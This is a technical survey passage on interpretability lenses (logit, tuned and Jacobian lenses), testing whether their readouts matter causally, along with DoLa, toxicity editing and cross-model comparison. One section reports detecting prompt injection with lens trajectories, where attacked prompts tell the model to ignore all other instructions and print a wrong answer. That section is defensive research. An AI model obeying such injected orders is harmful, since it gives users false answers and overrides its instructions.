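No one appears to have applied GPT-2's tuned lens to DistilGPT-2, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka did so with GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, networks that break one model's states down into features. When layers were matched by index, the reconstruction error at layer 5 was about 35 times as large as on GPT-2. When they were matched proportionally, about half of the features behaved similarly in the middle and late layers. A tool trained on the teacher therefore transfers much less well here than the LLaMA lens did to Vicuna.

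A distilled model with fewer layers keeps some of its teacher's abilities and loses others. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18", GPT-2 predicts a later year 94% of the time and DistilGPT-2 87%. In GPT-2, a head in layer 9 compares the years. A head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 attends to the text in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.945. Both heads are five-sixths of the way through their models, in the tenth of 12 layers and the fifth of six.

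The other task uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 gets 95% right and DistilGPT-2 35%, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random. DistilGPT-2 tends to pick the repeated name, perhaps because that name appears more often. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head in DistilGPT-2 that copies names as GPT-2's heads in layers 9 to 11 do, so for this task no way of matching layers can pair those heads with a counterpart.

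## Whether what a lens shows matters to the model

A lens decodes a single state, so its output can't show what the later layers do with that state. In a toy model without normalisation, the state has three entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. A's score is the first entry, B's score is the second, and the later layers add the third entry to the second. If the state at a middle layer is (2, 0, 5), the logit lens ranks A first, but the final state is (2, 5, 5), so the model outputs B. Setting the first entry of the middle state to 0 removes A's lead in the readout, but the model still outputs B. If the third entry is set to 0 instead, the readout stays the same and the model outputs A.

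*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, points out that in real models, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at, say, layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

A causal test changes a state, runs the remaining layers and checks whether the output changes. *MicroLens* (2026) did this on questions where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas before it can answer. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it for another concept there redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time. "Texas" was just as readable at the last token of the question, so a heatmap of the readouts shows it in both places, but swapping it at the last token after a certain layer almost never changed the answer.

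A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is readable inside it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took questions that several models got wrong and tested whether the right answer could be picked out from difficult alternatives inside the network. Depending on the model, the logit lens picked it out for 23% to 42% of the failures and a tuned lens for 33% to 43%. Some of this readability comes from the method, since a probe trained on random labels still flagged 10% to 15% of the failures. The two lenses also flagged partly different failures. Both flagged between 36% and 59% of the questions that at least one of them flagged.

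### Removing the directions a tuned lens depends on

Belrose and colleagues wanted to know whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They tested this in four steps:

1. They recorded one layer's states for 131,072 tokens of held-out text from the Pile.
2. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's output most. They call the size of that change the direction's influence and measure it as the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the removal.
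3. They searched again among the directions perpendicular to those already found, and continued until they had as many directions as the model is wide (1,024 for Pythia 410M).
4. They removed each direction from the model's own states at that layer, at every position in the text, and ran the remaining layers to see how far the model's output moved.

Removing a direction here means setting the state's value along it to the average over the text rather than to zero. Suppose a coordinate always lies between 9 and 11, and the later layers rely on it being about 10. Setting it to 10 would do little harm, but setting it to zero would wreck the output, even though the coordinate carries almost no information about the text.

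At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, directions that had more influence on the lens generally also had more influence on the model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Belrose and colleagues found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since removing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. One likely reason is that attention in the later layers carries a change to other positions, while the lens decodes each position separately.

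This is good evidence that the lens didn't learn to depend on features the model ignores. But it is an average over many texts and doesn't confirm any particular word in a readout.

### Whether the lens and the model shift the same way

A direction could matter to both the lens and the model but change their outputs in opposite ways. Belrose and colleagues tested for this on Pythia 160M. At each layer, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's component along them with the same component of a state from another, randomly chosen text. They did this at one position at a time and recorded how each token's log-probability changed in the lens's output and in the model's.

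They then computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of changes, giving less weight to rare tokens. A similarity of 1 means that the lens and the model shifted in the same direction, whatever the size of the changes.

The similarity rose with depth, as expected, because later states have fewer layers between them and the output. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

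### Repeating the test on Llama 3 8B

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses for models with up to 20 billion parameters, but ran these two tests only on models with 410 million and 160 million parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues later repeated the removal test on GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B. They searched for 16 directions at each layer they tested. As a control, which the original test lacked, they also removed random directions in the same way.

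Removing the most influential directions changed the output about a hundred times as much as removing random ones. The average KL divergence from removing the top eight directions was 0.39 to 0.48 on GPT-2 small and 0.69 to 0.81 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.002 to 0.007 for random directions. This was true of every lens tested, including the logit lens.

Another test measured whether each lens ranked its directions in the same order as the model did. On GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.71 for the full-rank tuned lens, 0.57 to 0.61 for the low-rank lenses and 0.40 for the logit lens. On Llama 3 8B, all the lenses scored between 0.52 and 0.65, so the test did not separate the trained lenses from the untrained logit lens. These correlations are lower than the 0.89 on Pythia 410M, but they cover only the 16 strongest directions instead of all of them, and directions that are all influential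 are harder to rank.

The rerun did not test whether the lens and the model shift the same way, so the evidence on that point comes only from Pythia 160M.

### The best place to read and the best place to edit

Some lenses provide both a readout and directions for editing a state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the Jacobian lens is useful for interventions and that the logit lens and tuned lens largely are not, but the results in *MicroLens* suggest this is too sweeping. On two-step questions, the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate step from layer 7 and the logit lens only from layer 22. But for changing what a token outputs, the logit lens's direction worked from layers 6 to 8, while the Jacobian lens's direction worked only from layers 22 to 30. The Jacobian lens's direction was better for changing what later tokens take from a position, and it worked only where that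 lens showed the word.

The Jacobian lens's swap tests carry over to at least one open model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a swap that succeeded 40% of the time on Claude succeeded 42% of the time on Qwen. The results are less encouraging on Minerva-7B, another open model. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the Jacobian lens found slightly more words that the model held back than the logit lens did, for example 25 against 21 between 61% and 94% of the way through the network. The causal test used only 25 prompts, 18 of them from a single category, and removing the false direction made the response worse in three cases. The researchers consider the lens more useful for reading than for intervening.

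The best layer for reading can differ from the best layer for editing even when no lens is involved. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the two on multimodal versions of Qwen, Phi-4 and MiniCPM. Steering, which means adding a direction to the states to change the model's behaviour, worked best at a layer before the one where a probe's accuracy levelled off, and the logit lens showed the answer later still. The proposed explanation is that an edit needs information already in the state and enough remaining layers to amplify it. A formula based on these two quantities predicted the best steering layer exactly on Qwen and to within one layer on Phi-4, but on MiniCPM steering worked best much later than predicted.

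If editing a model's activations doesn't change its behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the edited information. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at layer 9, where probes performed about as well as at any other layer, had no effect on the model's behaviour. Probes on the following layers detected the change at first, but it faded after a few layers, probably because the later layers corrected it. When the researchers steered at a range of layers, the change reached the output.

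### Answers from earlier layers under wrong examples

Some applications only need a readout to predict something useful, whether or not the model relies on it. For example, when a prompt contains wrong examples, an answer taken from an early layer can be better than the model's final answer. Halawi and colleagues first showed this with the logit lens, which works too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo to show the effect. Belrose and colleagues found it in those two families with the tuned lens. For most of the models and tasks they tried, some layer did better than the last one.

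The finding therefore holds for new families if the lens is good enough. Using it in practice is harder, because someone has to choose the layer without knowing the right answers. The best of many layers will sometimes beat the last one by luck, but on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models the drop after the early peak was too large to be luck.

### Detecting injected instructions

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine tasks. The attacked prompts ended with an order to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

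For each question, they recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer. They then trained two standard outlier detectors on normal prompts only and tested whether the attacked prompts stood out. The baseline used no lens. It measured how unusual the middle-layer state was by its Simplified Relative Mahalanobis distance.

Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for local outlier factor, which worked better than isolation forest for the tuned lens on most tasks. The logit lens did better with isolation forest on six of the nine tasks (0.89 on BoolQ and 0.93 on QNLI, for example), so the table makes it look weaker than it was.

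| Task | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73% → 32% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 44% → 25% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 67% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 54% → 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
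| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 54% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same) | 61% → 7% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ (science) | 96% → 63% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 83% → 49% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens beats the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens does almost as well. The baseline does as well or better on the other eight tasks and needs no trained lens, so these results show that the lens's trajectories contain the signal but don't give a practical reason to use them.

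Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with one more task. On the five tasks where the tuned lens was near-perfect on Pythia (BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2), the logit lens averaged 0.995, 0.995 and 0.999 on the three models. Trained lenses scored between 0.992 and 0.998. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude the large gap between the tuned lens and the logit lens seems specific to Pythia.

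At 70 billion parameters, the trained lens scored higher on some knowledge questions, with 0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 against 0.56 on SciQ. A detector with a score of 0.67 would still miss many attacks. The comparison covers only lenses, so it doesn't show whether the middle-layer baseline would also match them on Llama.

### DoLa on ten models

DoLa is a decoding method that uses the logit lens to make a model more accurate. Chuang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, assumed that later layers add factual knowledge, so a true answer gains more probability than a false one between an early layer and the last. At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then drops tokens with very low final probability and ranks the rest by their final probability divided by their early probability.

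Suppose the model continues "The capital of Australia is" with these probabilities:

| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Last divided by early | DoLa's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Melbourne | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The model would answer "Sydney" and DoLa would answer "Canberra". But if the early layer gave all three cities the same probability, dividing by it would not change their ranking, and DoLa would also answer "Sydney".

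The original DoLa results came only from first-generation Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models. The table gives accuracy in per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models prefer true answers to common misconceptions, and on the news part of FACTOR, where a model must pick the factual continuation of a text.

| Model | TruthfulQA | with DoLa | FACTOR | with DoLa |
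|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

With DoLa, only the original Llama 7B improves clearly on both tests. Pythia gains on one and loses on the other. None of the other eight models gains more than one point on either test, and Qwen 2 72B loses five points on TruthfulQA. Da Silva and colleagues tried several ranges of early layers and several cut-offs for unlikely tokens, then reported the best setting for each model. This favours DoLa, so the lack of improvement in most models is more convincing.

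Part of the original gain also came from a scoring mistake. Chuang and colleagues added up DoLa's raw scores over the tokens of an answer as if they were log-probabilities. A log-probability is never positive, but DoLa's scores can be, so an answer with ten tokens scoring +0.5 each would beat one with four such tokens just because it is longer. On a TruthfulQA measure of how much probability the true answers receive, Llama 7B reportedly rose from 0.41 to 0.64, but with correct scoring it rose to 0.52.

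Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to investigate why DoLa fails. In the models they plot, the right and wrong answers both have low probability through most of the network, then rise sharply at the same layer. Early layers therefore contain little information that distinguishes the two answers, as in the example where all three cities start out equal.

### Where toxicity is visible and where removing it works

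Belrose and colleagues used lenses to try to make five small models less toxic. They decoded the vectors that feed-forward layers add to the residual stream, ranked them by how offensive their top tokens were, and switched off the most offensive ones. On OPT-125M, switching off 20 vectors reduced the share of toxic continuations from 50% to 39% with the tuned lens and to 43% with the logit lens, while perplexity hardly changed. On GPT-2 medium, GPT-Neo 125M and two small Pythia models, toxicity did not fall by more than 2%.

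Pettyjohn and colleagues studied the same problem with their low-rank lenses. They ran Llama 3 8B on 200 toxic prompts, decoded the output of each attention head and counted the toxic words among its top 50 tokens. Five heads accounted for about 35% of these words. Switching off the 15 heads with the highest counts reduced toxicity by 16.7%, while switching off 15 random heads slightly increased it. This is a causal effect, but its size depends on the lens used to choose the heads. Switching off heads chosen with the logit lens reduced toxicity by 7.3%, and switching off those chosen with a full-rank tuned lens reduced it by 0.8%, although all the lenses ranked the same head first. These are single runs, so differences of a few points could be noise.

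They then went beyond attention heads and subtracted a toxic direction at six kinds of location in each layer. To compare the locations fairly, they allowed perplexity to rise by at most 10%. On Llama 3 8B, the outputs of the feed-forward parts contained the least visible toxicity, but editing them reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. The inputs to those parts looked very toxic, but editing them made the model more toxic.

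Across the six kinds of location, visible toxicity and the effect of editing had a rank correlation of −0.43. With only six items, that could easily be chance, so the feed-forward results are more informative than the overall correlation. The best location to edit also varied by model. Editing the input to attention removed 2.2 times as much toxicity on GPT-2 small as the older method of editing heads, but had almost no effect on Llama 3 8B.

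The approach largely stopped working on Llama 3.3 70B. The five most toxic heads accounted for only about 10% of the visible toxicity, and switching off the 15 worst heads reduced toxicity by 4.1%, compared with 0.5% for random heads. Because the test used only 40 prompts, Pettyjohn and colleagues treat the two reductions as no different.

A lens was more useful for choosing a layer in their experiment on two-step factual questions. They wrote a second version of each question that states the intermediate fact, then subtracted the model's state for the ordinary question from its state for the explicit one. Adding this difference into the model as it answered the ordinary question raised the probability of the right answer from 1.3% to 8.3% on Llama 3 8B and from 2.9% to 14.6% on the 70B model. It did not help GPT-2 small, which did worse on the explicit questions to begin with.

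The researchers used the lens to choose the layer for the addition, picking the one where the answer's probability differed most between the explicit and ordinary versions. When they added the difference at four times its normal strength, the layer chosen by the low-rank lens gave 61% of the best possible gain on Llama 3 8B and 82% on the 70B model, compared with 34% and 66% for the last layer. At normal strength, the last layer was the best choice, so the lens didn't help.

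### How to compare two models fairly

A researcher might want to know whether answers become fixed at similar points in Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) and Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers). The steps below address the problems described so far.

1. Use the same text for both models, including the kind of text that each model normally produces. If one model reads easy sentences and the other hard ones, the difference may come from the text. The models also split words differently, so the researcher should compare positions where both have just finished the same word. An answer can be one token in one model and three in the other, which affects how early it appears. *Silent Dissent* (2026) handles names by taking the first token of each important word, using the best rank among them, and dropping tokens that two names share.

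2. Fit each lens to the exact model it will decode, with the same amount and kind of text. The Gemma lens available on Neuronpedia was fitted on the base model, so the researchers behind *Silent Dissent* fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned model before using it. A lens from the wrong model can make two models look more different than they are.

3. Match layers by relative depth and plot the whole curve. Layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B corresponds to layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B, but the match is less reliable between families than within one, so a conclusion should not depend on a single pair of layers. Leave the last layer out of any average, because every correctly fitted lens reproduces the model's output there, which makes all lenses look better than they are.

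4. Measure the KL divergence at each position between the lens and its own model's output, and then average. Comparing a lens with the true next word would mix up the quality of the lens with the quality of the model, and Llama 3.3 70B is a much better model than Pythia 6.9B. Averaging the distributions before comparing them can hide errors that cancel out. For a Jacobian lens, the researcher also needs questions with a known hidden step, because matching the next token is not its purpose.

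5. Run each lens again with its matrix replaced by the identity and its offset by zero. The result must equal the logit lens exactly, which catches coding mistakes. It also shows how much the fitted matrix adds. If Llama's early layers are readable with the identity and Pythia's only with a trained matrix, the models differ in how they store information and not necessarily in how much they have worked out.

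6. Check whether the lens is favouring common words. A lens on GPT-2 once appeared to win a comparison because it returned mostly commas and spaces, which are often the right answer. The researcher can count how many different top tokens each lens produces, report content words separately from words like "the", and compare the lens with one that returns the model's average distribution at every position. A lens that does no better than this average has found nothing specific to the text.

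7. Test causally any readout that the conclusion depends on. If "Texas" appears at half depth in both models, the researcher should swap it for another state at that position in each, and also change a random direction by the same amount, since any large disturbance can alter an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a test of this kind for DeepSeek's distilled models and the Qwen2.5 models they came from. It removes a direction at four depths, from 50% to 97% of the way through the network, and counts how often the answer switches between right and wrong. Counting only these switches misses a change from one wrong answer to another, so it helps to measure the KL divergence in the output too. The 32B models have only 20 questions each, so a single changed answer moves the result by five percentage points. If no single layer has an effect, the researcher should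 edit several neighbouring layers together before concluding that the model doesn't use the word, because later layers can undo a change made at one.
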